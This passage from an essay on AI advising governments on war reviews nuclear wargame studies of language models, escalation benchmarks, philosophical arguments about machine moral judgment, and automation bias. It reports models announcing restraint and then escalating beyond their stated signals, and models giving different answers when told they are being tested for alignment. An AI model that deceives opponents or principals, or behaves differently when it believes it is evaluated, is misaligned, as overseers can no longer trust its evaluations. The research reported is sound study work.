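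In the other exercise, also in July 2025, a team planning for the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, which the players noticed only half an hour into the game. Even then, one of them defended it because the machine had said it was okay. The delay nearly made the team lose the game. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. If it is typical, getting a plausible plan from a machine before anyone has thought about the problem can itself do damage.

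### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Neither exercise tested how a model conducts a long contest against an opponent trying to outwit it. Payne (2026) tested this in *AI Arms and Influence* with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads.

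Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action didn't have to match, so a model could announce restraint and then attack. Both sides moved at the same time, so they had to predict each other's moves instead of just reacting. They chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. They read a description of each option but did not see the numbers that ranked them.

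The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise the side with more territory won when time ran out. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that a simulated accident would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

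| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves, but the percentages include them. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

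King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* and Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* both give a higher figure than any in the table because they count the games in which at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, which was 95 per cent, or 20 out of 21. The table shows how often each model did so. Payne also gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

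These figures may slightly overstate how often the models chose to fire. They seem to include every move above a certain rung of the ladder, and two of the higher rungs are only threats. Some accidents may also have pushed a threat past that rung. Nuclear use was much rarer per move than per game. Payne lists only 28 moves at this level that were followed by another turn, out of about 650 moves.

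All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, takes its title from this count. Including accidents makes sense because real crises have them, but the designer chose how likely they were. The number of all-out wars is therefore weak evidence of how often a real crisis would end in one.

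### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline, mostly because it said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents learned that they could safely go further than it would. It won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of them, the side with more territory after turn 15 would get the rights to some rare minerals. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

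These games differed in more than their deadlines. The instructions for one scenario with a deadline stated that success required "decisive nuclear action", and those for another stated that "all options must be considered" to save the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The game about minerals is better evidence for the deadline's effect, because its instructions contained nothing in favour of nuclear weapons, but it is hard to conclude much from a dozen games.

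Even so, the reversal should worry anyone who tests such systems. A model that looks cautious in open-ended games might give very different advice to a cabinet facing a deadline. GPT-5.2 did keep some restraint under pressure. It never deliberately chose all-out war, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets.

### Why nobody gave ground

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, in about 7 per cent of moves.

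Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. One scenario warned players that their allies would desert them if they backed down. The scoring could not reward a bargain like the one in 1962, when Nikita Khrushchev removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island, which left both countries better off than a war would have.

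The models were also bad at the decision that faced the general at the river. According to Payne, they usually pressed on and seldom recognised when an attacker should stop, although Claude sometimes paused to consolidate its gains. Again, it is hard to tell whether they misjudged the situation or understood the game, since players won by pressing on.

### Models that explain their opponents

The written reasoning from these games is useful evidence about abduction, because the models repeatedly had to explain surprising behaviour. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in 60 to 70 per cent of cases at higher levels it went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 noticed the mismatch and suggested that Claude either couldn't predict how others would read its moves or couldn't control its own escalation. Payne thinks Claude exceeded its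 signals deliberately. GPT-5.2 produced an explanation, as abduction requires, but it was probably wrong.

Gemini made a more revealing mistake. Shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike. This hypothesis was right, but Gemini then forecast only another threat. Human intelligence services have made this kind of mistake too. It suggests that the models are worse at choosing which explanation to act on than at generating explanations. Success in mathematics offers the least reassurance about their ability to make that choice.

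The models had to write their reasoning before choosing an action, but that doesn't prove that the reasoning determined the action. Their forecasts were also less accurate than they look. Two thirds of Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move, on a ladder that went up to 1,000. But every conventional option lay between 3 and 100, so a forecast of economic sanctions counted as accurate even if the opponent launched a full-scale invasion.

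### Other models and other games

Payne calls this amount of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. But no humans played his game, so nobody knows whether they would have done better under the same rules. All three models are also now out of date. Other experiments help with both problems.

The earliest well-known studies of language models in simulated conflicts date from 2024. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally took extreme actions, including using nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 12 newer models. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues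 compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses changed when the scenario did.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison with people, though only with students. Groups at American universities played four simulated crises, including ones over Taiwan and Greenland. Six models, including GPT-5.2, then got the same briefings and choices. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. With three to six options per choice, the second-round figures are about what random guessing would achieve.

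A model that disagrees with the students is not necessarily at fault. The students escalated in the second round too, so escalation over the course of a crisis is not unique to machines. The models' written reasons were mostly about cooperation and stability, and were very different in tone from Payne's games.

The largest recent test produced a similar result on nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in a crisis. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, GPT-5.2 chose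 nuclear threats or use only about 4 percentage points more often, a much smaller change than it showed in the tournament.

In September 2026, League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* described a wargame between two nuclear powers played by AI. To the researchers' surprise, the two sides avoided war over several turns, despite some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then raised the stakes. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay reports on simulations of a war over Taiwan and of a larger conflict that also involved Russia. Nuclear weapons tended to be used when one side was about to lose the conventional war, usually in limited numbers. Most of the wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

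None of these directly replicates the tournament, because a single question has no opponent who fired last turn and no score to catch up on. But together they make it unlikely that current models choose nuclear weapons regardless of the circumstances. Much of the escalation in the tournament probably came from its rules and scenarios. There is better evidence that models are ready to make threats, since they did so both in a long game and in response to single questions.

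Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the prompts, and for 24 per cent it mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A cabinet might get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war and not get it again if it asked an hour later. This inconsistency is a serious defect in an adviser, but it is easier to detect in a machine than in a person, because staff can ask the machine the same question a hundred times and compare the answers. Keay uses models in roughly this way, running a simulation hundreds of times to map the paths a crisis might take. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes trying another use, having a model play the enemy in a wargame with NATO defence attachés.

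### Skill and the choice of purpose

Models build reputations and exploit them, explain puzzling behaviour and plan around what an opponent expects, so the technical claim that machines can't reason strategically now looks weak. But models also misread each other and change their answers for no good reason, so a government shouldn't necessarily trust their advice. These faults are a matter of degree, though, and people have most of them too.

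This skill does not determine what a state should want, just as it did not for the programs that play chess and Diplomacy. The tournament's designer chose territory as the measure of winning. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and the final balance was almost even. Payne says the model appeared "pathologically passive" in such games. A government that cared more about avoiding nuclear war than about the disputed land might call the same game the best result of the tournament. Both assessments fit the record and differ only in judgment, in the economist's sense of deciding how much each outcome is worth.

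AI may influence the purposes of a war even if it only gives advice. Payne's scenarios made the stakes clear but left the models to work out their own detailed objectives. GPT-5.2 wrote that it wanted to keep its alliance credible while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". Payne suspects that this preference came from training in which people rated the model's answers, though he can't confirm it from outside OpenAI. If he is right, an AI adviser given a vague request may supply a purpose it acquired from its developer's training, and a cabinet could act on that purpose without having discussed it.

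A model may also assume different values depending on which state it advises. In otherwise identical crises, the models in the study by Jensen and colleagues chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. But a minister who reads the recommendation can't tell how much of it comes from the crisis and how much from the model's assumptions about what a state like hers would want.

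None of these experiments addresses who has the authority to start a war or who should be held responsible for it. Keay writes that political responsibility and moral reasoning cannot be automated, but his simulations give no evidence for or against that. A record of which targets GPT-5.2 spared also cannot show whether it had moral reasons for sparing them.

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but such models already advise human strategists. A cabinet that uses such a model could at least tell it which concessions are acceptable and check whether its advice changes when the question omits the deadline.

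## Moral judgment: rules, reasons and feeling

In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets. A human leader who spared the enemy's cities might have cared about the people in them, or might only have wanted to avoid a bigger strike in return. Many philosophers think moral judgment depends on the reason for acting, and that a machine can at best behave as a person with good judgment would. Some argue that nobody can write morality down as rules for a machine to follow. Others argue that a machine can't act for moral reasons, or that it lacks feelings that good judgment requires. These arguments are mostly about weapons, so they need testing again on a cabinet's decision whether to go to war.

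### Morality without a rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never answer. Their anti-codifiability argument runs:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify it, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
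3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

This argument is conceptual, and most of the support offered for it concerns the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would keep turning up in which following it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that general principles play any part in moral judgment. Even philosophers who believe in principles mostly accept that people need judgment to apply them. W. D. Ross, for instance, thought that someone whose duties conflict can only study the situation until she forms an opinion about which duty matters more.

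The premise seems at least as plausible for a cabinet as for a soldier. Ministers could memorize every condition of the just war tradition and still not know how many rounds of failed talks make war a last resort, or whether a promise to an ally binds them after the ally has broken its own.

The first premise is much less plausible now than when it was proposed. John Danaher objected to it in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), arguing that a machine could infer moral principles from a large set of sample cases. Developers have since trained models in roughly this way, as they have for other skills that nobody can state as rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments, and today's general-purpose models have learned from far more moral argument in ordinary text.

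A defender could reply that the trained network is itself a code, since it consists of numbers and step-by-step arithmetic. But if that counts as codifying moral judgment, a complete description of a judge's brain might count too, which would undermine the second premise. Purves and colleagues also leave open what moral judgment needs besides rules. They mention consciousness, practical wisdom, and the habit of adjusting principles and intuitions to each other until they fit. Whether a machine could be conscious is disputed. Language models already adjust principles to cases, at least in the text they produce.

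Part of the argument still holds. If nobody can write down what good moral judgment is, nobody can check a machine against a full specification of it, so developers have to compare its answers with people's. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) explains that this is unsatisfactory because a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. Morality has no check comparable to mathematical proof that would expose such mistakes. Most of the judgments behind Delphi came from educated people in the United States, and no further test could establish that those people were right about war.

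### How models' verdicts compare with people's

On everyday questions, the best models now mostly reach the same verdicts as people. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and to several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority 88 or 89 per cent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88 per cent). *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which readers thought models' moral advice was at least as good as that of professional ethicists.

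People and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one case, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse that the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people, who cited it more than any other principle in cases about excuses. This could matter between states, because an alliance is a promise. A model might agree that a government should defend its ally, but only because the ally's people would otherwise suffer. It might then advise abandoning the ally if little suffering was likely.

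These differences are easy to exaggerate, because people differed from each other almost as much as they differed from the models. When people picked principles for the cases about excuses, the overlap between two annotators averaged 0.27, where 1 means identical choices, and the overlap between an annotator and a model averaged 0.24. The models did, however, lean consistently towards certain reasons. There were also only five annotators, with a broadly Central European background.

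Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar gap in how models explain people's conduct. They presented people and five models with a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. People and most of the models judged that reporting reflected better on the doctor's character. But people thought the doctor who reported was no keener to help others than the one who kept quiet, and suspected more hostility. Every model rated the doctor who reported as keener to help, and most rated that doctor as little or no more hostile. Cabinets have to judge motives, for example when an enemy offers a ceasefire, and an AI adviser that judges motives too generously could mislead them. The experiment did not test judgments about enemies, though, and some of its models, such as GPT-4o, are old.

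A different worry is that models' moral choices may lack coherence, which Miller and colleagues tested for in JUDGE. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three targets of equal military value. Attacking the first would force civilians to watch soldiers die, the second would damage an ally's tanks, and the third would destroy a religious site. A model that judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first can't be choosing the least wrong option, because it judges each option worse than one of the others.

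Wasson and colleagues gave five models 12 sets of such choices each. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's answers fitted a single ranking of moral values at least slightly, but the model followed a ranking at least nine times in ten in only 8 sets. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the model failed to have one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of cases, Grok rated physical harm the worst kind of wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other. Averaging each model's answers hid these inconsistencies and made four of the five seem to have a clear hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's.

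The test was hard because it took the first word of each answer, before the model could reason, and a cabinet would be unlikely to use a model that way. People's moral choices also change with the order of the options. But a minister who sees one fluent answer cannot tell whether it would change if the options were reordered.

Models may change their moral emphasis for other reasons that should not matter. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that they adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. The prompts about a nuclear launch in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) contained no moral vocabulary, but in the most desperate scenario Claude Opus used a Japanese word for moral duty in 37 per cent of its Japanese answers and the word "moral" in 3 per cent of its English ones. Two allied governments could ask the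 same model the same question and get quite different kinds of moral advice.

### Models asked to start a war

Most of these tests concern private life, and the military ones tend to concern targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) covers the conduct of a war and explicitly excludes the question of when a state may start one. In *The Prompt War* (2025), Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, tested models on the decision to start a war, using 640 invented scenarios. He found that popular support at home and a good chance of success did most to make a model intervene. Deaths, international condemnation and economic damage each had about half as much effect.

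*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a later, larger experiment. It asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to order a full-scale war. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average rating was 21. For 17 of the 20 models, the chance of success affected the rating most.

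Chupilkin then added one sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values." The average fell to 7, and civilian deaths became the largest influence on 12 models. Judging by their answers, the models mostly gave less weight to success and popularity rather than more weight to civilian deaths.

Success and domestic support are legitimate considerations. The just war tradition requires a reasonable hope of success, and a democracy should hesitate to fight a war its people oppose. The omission of the war's cause is more striking. The prompt gave the objective only as compelling "a change in the other government's policy", and a just war theorist would first want to know which policy. The models had to reply with only a number, so nobody can tell whether a longer reply would have included that question.

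The change after one added sentence is the most worrying result for a government, because officials who openly test a model's values may see different priorities from the ones it applies in a crisis. Politicians also talk more about civilian lives when they know voters are listening, but they are harder to retest than a model.

These are technical faults in what models have learned, not the result of too few written rules, and developers may reduce them. The anti-codifiability argument was meant to hold for every future machine, but it now serves as a list of faults to test for, both in AI that cabinets use and in weapons.

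### The right decision for the wrong reasons

Purves and colleagues' second argument is that people who use force in war ought to act for the right reasons, and that a machine can't act for moral reasons at all. If so, something is wrong with letting a machine decide even when it decides correctly.

Purves and colleagues imagine two soldiers. One is a racist who joins the army in a just war of defence and kills only enemy soldiers, following every rule, but does it because he hates their ethnic group. The other is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war without caring about the people those laws protect. Many of us would be uneasy about sending either man to fight. Some sociopaths will get into any army, but a policy of recruiting them in large numbers would be much worse. Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons resembles such a policy.

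The argument seems to fit cabinets better than soldiers. Soldiers fight largely because they are ordered to, whereas ministers choose what a war is for. The just war tradition also requires "right intention", meaning that a state with a just cause must fight for that cause and not use it as a pretext. Augustine told the Roman general Boniface that the aim of war should be peace. International law has no such requirement, partly because intentions are hard to prove.

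The claim that machines can't act for moral reasons rests on a disputed view of their minds. On one account, acting for a reason requires something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the act. On another, the fact must strike the agent as important when she thinks about what to do. Purves and colleagues say that AI meets neither condition, but they were writing in 2015 about weapons that could not have played chess or held a conversation. A current model can object to a bombing plan because civilians live near the target, and drop the objection on learning that they have left. Philosophers disagree about whether that is acting for a moral reason, much as they disagree about whether AI agents have intentions. No test of the model's behaviour will persuade those who think that belief requires consciousness.

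### Whom the difference wrongs

Suppose a small democracy has been invaded and asks its neighbour for help. The neighbour's president studies the evidence for two days and decides to fight, because the people under attack have a right to govern themselves and will lose it without her army. In a second version, parliament has given a machine the authority to decide, and it makes the same decision from the same evidence. The two wars then go exactly alike, with the same casualties. If acting for the right reasons matters in itself, someone in the second version should have a complaint that no one has in the first.

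The invading soldiers don't seem to have one. They die in the same battles, for the same cause, at the hands of the same people, whether a machine or a person made the decision to fight. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it matters much whether a machine or a person kills a combatant. It is harder still to explain why it matters much which of them made the decision to fight, when people do the killing either way.

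The legal scholar Christof Heyns pointed out that a person targeted by an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, even in vain. Governments often make such appeals to each other through diplomacy. An envoy might ask a president for another week to arrange a withdrawal, and she might be moved to grant it. Heyns's objection could therefore extend to a machine that decides in her place. But the objection has little force if the machine would also have granted the week. If it would have refused, the objection is about how well the machine decides, which is a technical matter.

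The conscripts on the president's own side have a better case. They can reasonably object to risking their lives unless somebody with authority over them has considered whether the cause is worth it, and in the second version nobody has. Yet they could make much the same objection if parliament had handed the decision to a wise foreign general, who has a mind and would consider it carefully. Parliament seems to wrong them by giving away a decision it owed them.

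Citizens have a related complaint, because they are entitled to the reasons for a war and to a chance to dispute them. Even if a machine publishes excellent reasons, the minister who defends them in parliament may not believe them, and may not know whether a good counterargument should change the decision. The president can remedy this by adopting the machine's reasons as her own, just as a state can adopt a purpose that a machine suggested. The argument therefore counts against letting a machine make the decision but not against letting it advise, provided that someone in office actually accepts its reasons. This moral argument rests on what a government owes its citizens, so it does not depend on what goes on inside the machine.

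Reasons also affect what happens after the decision, though the imaginary case leaves this out by making both wars identical. A leader who fights to free a neighbour will probably stop when the neighbour is free, but one who wants its gas fields may not. A government therefore has a practical reason to care that models and people reach the same verdict on different grounds, because those grounds may lead to different verdicts next time.

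Even Purves and colleagues allow that the objection can be outweighed if machines make far fewer mistakes. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher compares a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that has no moral judgment and does so 5 per cent of the time. It would be hard to tell the families of those killed in the soldier's 15 extra mistakes per hundred that their relatives died so that somebody could act for the right reasons. But nobody has such error rates for decisions to go to war, because wars are few and people still disagree about which of them were mistakes. A machine's defenders would therefore struggle to show that it made few enough mistakes to outweigh the objection.

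### A man holding up his trousers

George Orwell fought against Franco's forces in the Spanish Civil War. In his essay "Looking Back on the Spanish War" he describes going out one morning to snipe at the enemy trenches. A man jumped out and ran along the top of the trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, because he had come to shoot at "Fascists" and a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature".

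Michael Walzer discusses the episode and several like it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The rules of war allowed Orwell to shoot, since a soldier remains a legitimate target even while running or taking a bath. A machine that followed the law perfectly would have fired. Walzer still thinks such refusals are central to why war has rules, because they recognise the enemy as someone with a life of his own.

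People argue from such cases that moral judgment requires feeling. Orwell's sympathy let him see something important that no rule had told him to look for. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack mental capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions.

The episode is weaker evidence than it seems. Orwell said that it proved nothing much, and admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench. The man may have been carrying a message that helped to kill some of Orwell's comrades, in which case sparing him was kind but perhaps not right. Reluctance to kill can also make very little difference. In another of Walzer's examples, the poet Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War, looked through his rifle's telescopic sight and saw a German bathing. He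 disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant and didn't stay to watch him kill the German.

Developers could presumably train a weapon to hold its fire when an enemy poses no immediate threat. It might spare more enemy soldiers than human troops do, and those soldiers would have good reason to prefer it. Some people would still deny that this was mercy, because the machine felt nothing for the people it spared. Whether a machine could feel anything is also disputed. Mercy may well require feeling by definition, but it doesn't follow that good decisions require mercy in that sense.

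### Machines without fear or revenge

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, sees machines' lack of feeling as an advantage. He thinks the feelings that matter most on a battlefield are fear, anger and the wish for revenge, and that machines would behave better without them. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* relies heavily on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and well over a third thought torture acceptable to save a comrade or get important information. Troops who were very angry were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

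A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target instead of shooting first. It can also combine more information than a person can, and report crimes that a soldier's friends would cover up. Arkin hopes it could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to what one already expects. This habit may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin claims that such machines could do better than soldiers, whose standard of conduct, on his evidence, is not very high. He doesn't claim that the machines would be perfect or that anyone has built one.

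His view gets some support from a recent article that argues the opposite. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in which every report pointed to the enemy's position. Ramos, then leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, gave permission to fire, and his men hit the wrong place and wounded two of their own side. He concludes that in close combat "AI computes; it does not judge", and that a person must decide. But his mistake was about where the enemy was, and he grants that software might have caught it. The incident is a strong argument for better information, but it offers little evidence on whether moral judgment needs a human.

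Some of Arkin's evidence, however, is awkward for his argument. He cites a wartime study that reported that only 15 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned that figure, but if it is even roughly right, reluctance like Orwell's was common. Removing soldiers' feelings would remove that restraint along with the cruelty.

Arkin says he is mostly concerned with how people fight, not why they go to war, but some of his reasons also apply to cabinets. Leaders fear for their careers, even if they may not fear for their lives, and a president who expects to lose office by backing down has a selfish motive to go on. A machine has no election to win or reputation to protect. Governments also fit evidence to their expectations, even when they have months to think, as the American and British governments did with Iraq's supposed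 weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion.

Today's language models learned from what people wrote, including what they wrote in anger, so they are not the unemotional robots Arkin described. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), inducing an emotion reversed up to 20 per cent of models' moral verdicts. Models judged acts more acceptable when the induced emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. More capable models were less susceptible. Chupilkin's models were more willing to start popular wars when told to act as a country's leader, even though models don't face elections.

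Defenders of autonomous weapons can take a more modest position. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes a reply by Susanne Burri, who argues that a weapon needn't be a sophisticated moral thinker or be able to reason about whole missions if a conscientious officer uses it only where simple signs are enough to show that killing is permissible. A cabinet can't use this argument so easily, because it would have to find a class of wars that simple signs are enough to justify. Automated self-defence is an attempt to define such a class, but it fails when the signs are misleading.

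### Cold violence

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept that soldiers often commit atrocities in a rage, but object that Arkin and his allies overlook killing that people have organised calmly and carried out as a routine. In the Boer War, British troops swept the countryside in drives, measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared out women and children. In the Nazi camps, guards sorted prisoners by the colour of a triangle on their clothes. Renic and Schwarz use these extreme cases to identify a process that also occurs in milder forms, and they don't regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to genocide.

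Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued that people kill more readily when an authority has approved it, when the work is divided into routine steps that leave no occasion for doubt, and when the victims no longer seem human. In Vietnam, the body count misled Washington about its progress and also gave units that had to produce enemy dead a reason to treat anyone in a conical hat as an enemy. Wayne Smith, a medic, called the result "a real incentivizing of death". Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three effects, because the machine's apparent superiority acts as the authority, its operator handles one small step, and the target is a pattern in data.

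Arkin could answer that he wants machines with built-in legal limits, which the men who ran the camps did not have. But his own list of the causes of war crimes includes pressure for a high body count and the calculation that killing civilians will help to win. He says that this kind of calculation is alien to AI, which seems too confident. A system told to maximise enemy dead, with loose rules about who counted as an enemy, could do what the worst units did in Vietnam without hatred.

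History therefore gives good reason to doubt that calm produces restraint. It gives much weaker reason to think that machines would be worse than people, because people ran all of these systems, and some of those people were calm. Renic and Schwarz reply that human systems often fail to recognise when to stop, but autonomous weapons lack the capacity to do so. This part of their case again depends on a contested view of what machines can grasp. The rest concerns what happens to the people around the machine, and would hold even if the machine had a mind.

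It also applies to cabinets more directly than Orwell's story does. Clearing the Boer countryside and counting bodies in Vietnam were policies that people made at desks. Barack Obama said of the American drone programme that it "starts giving you the illusion that it is not war", and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone involved that it was. If each strike arrives as a well-argued recommendation with low expected losses, a government could drift into a war without making any one decision that felt like starting it. But Obama noticed the danger from the White House, so a leader can feel that something has gone wrong without meeting the victims.

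### Feeling at a distance

Feeling does influence cabinets' decisions, usually through pictures. In February 1991, American aircraft destroyed long columns of Iraqi vehicles retreating from Kuwait. Concern that the war was turning into a slaughter helped persuade President George H. W. Bush to stop it after 100 hours of ground fighting, though he had also achieved his stated purpose of freeing Kuwait. Within weeks, Saddam Hussein used his remaining forces to crush uprisings in the south and north of Iraq, killing tens of thousands of people. Bush may still have been right to stop. But people sympathize mostly with those they can see, and a machine that gave equal weight to deaths whether or not they were shown on television might have been a useful adviser to him.

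A related argument holds that only those with something to lose from a war should decide whether to start it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens would hesitate to vote for a war because they would have to fight in it, pay for it and repair the damage, whereas a monarch could start one without giving up his banquets or hunts. A machine is in the monarch's position, and so are many elected leaders, whose own children seldom serve. Kant's remedy was to require the consent of the citizens who would bear these burdens. A parliament can apply this remedy whether a person or a machine made the case for war, provided that it votes before the first attack.

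## Human judgment when a machine advises

A parliament that votes for war simply because a machine recommended it still formally makes the decision, but its approval adds very little. One test is whether a serious mistake in the machine's advice would have changed the vote. For example, the software might have mistaken an annual military exercise for preparations to invade. If nobody would have noticed, the vote offered no protection against that mistake.

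How often people fail this test is a technical question. Most of the evidence so far comes from decisions about targets, and some of it applies to cabinet decisions better than the rest.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. A minister makes an error of commission if she approves a strike on a convoy because the software has identified it as a missile convoy, even though her ambassador has described it as a relief convoy. She makes an error of omission if she ignores the ambassador's warning of an invasion because the software has raised no alarm.

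Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe two motives for deferring to a machine's advice in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Accepting a ready-made answer saves some of the effort of thinking. People may also practise "moral buffering", relying on a machine so that they will feel less guilt if things go badly. Ministers have a further motive, because they can tell an inquiry that they followed the system's advice.

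More reliable systems can make the bias worse, because people who have seen a system get many answers right have little reason to check the next one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. Suppose a system judges correctly whether a ship carries weapons 90 per cent of the time, an analyst does so 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In every 100 cases they will disagree on 34, on average, with the system right in 27 (0.9 × 0.3) and the analyst in 7 (0.1 × 0.7). If the analyst always overrules the system, accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 70. She improves on the system only if she can pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half the time,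 which is hard to do. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Paul Lushenko (2026) of the US Army War College cites research in which people and machines working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

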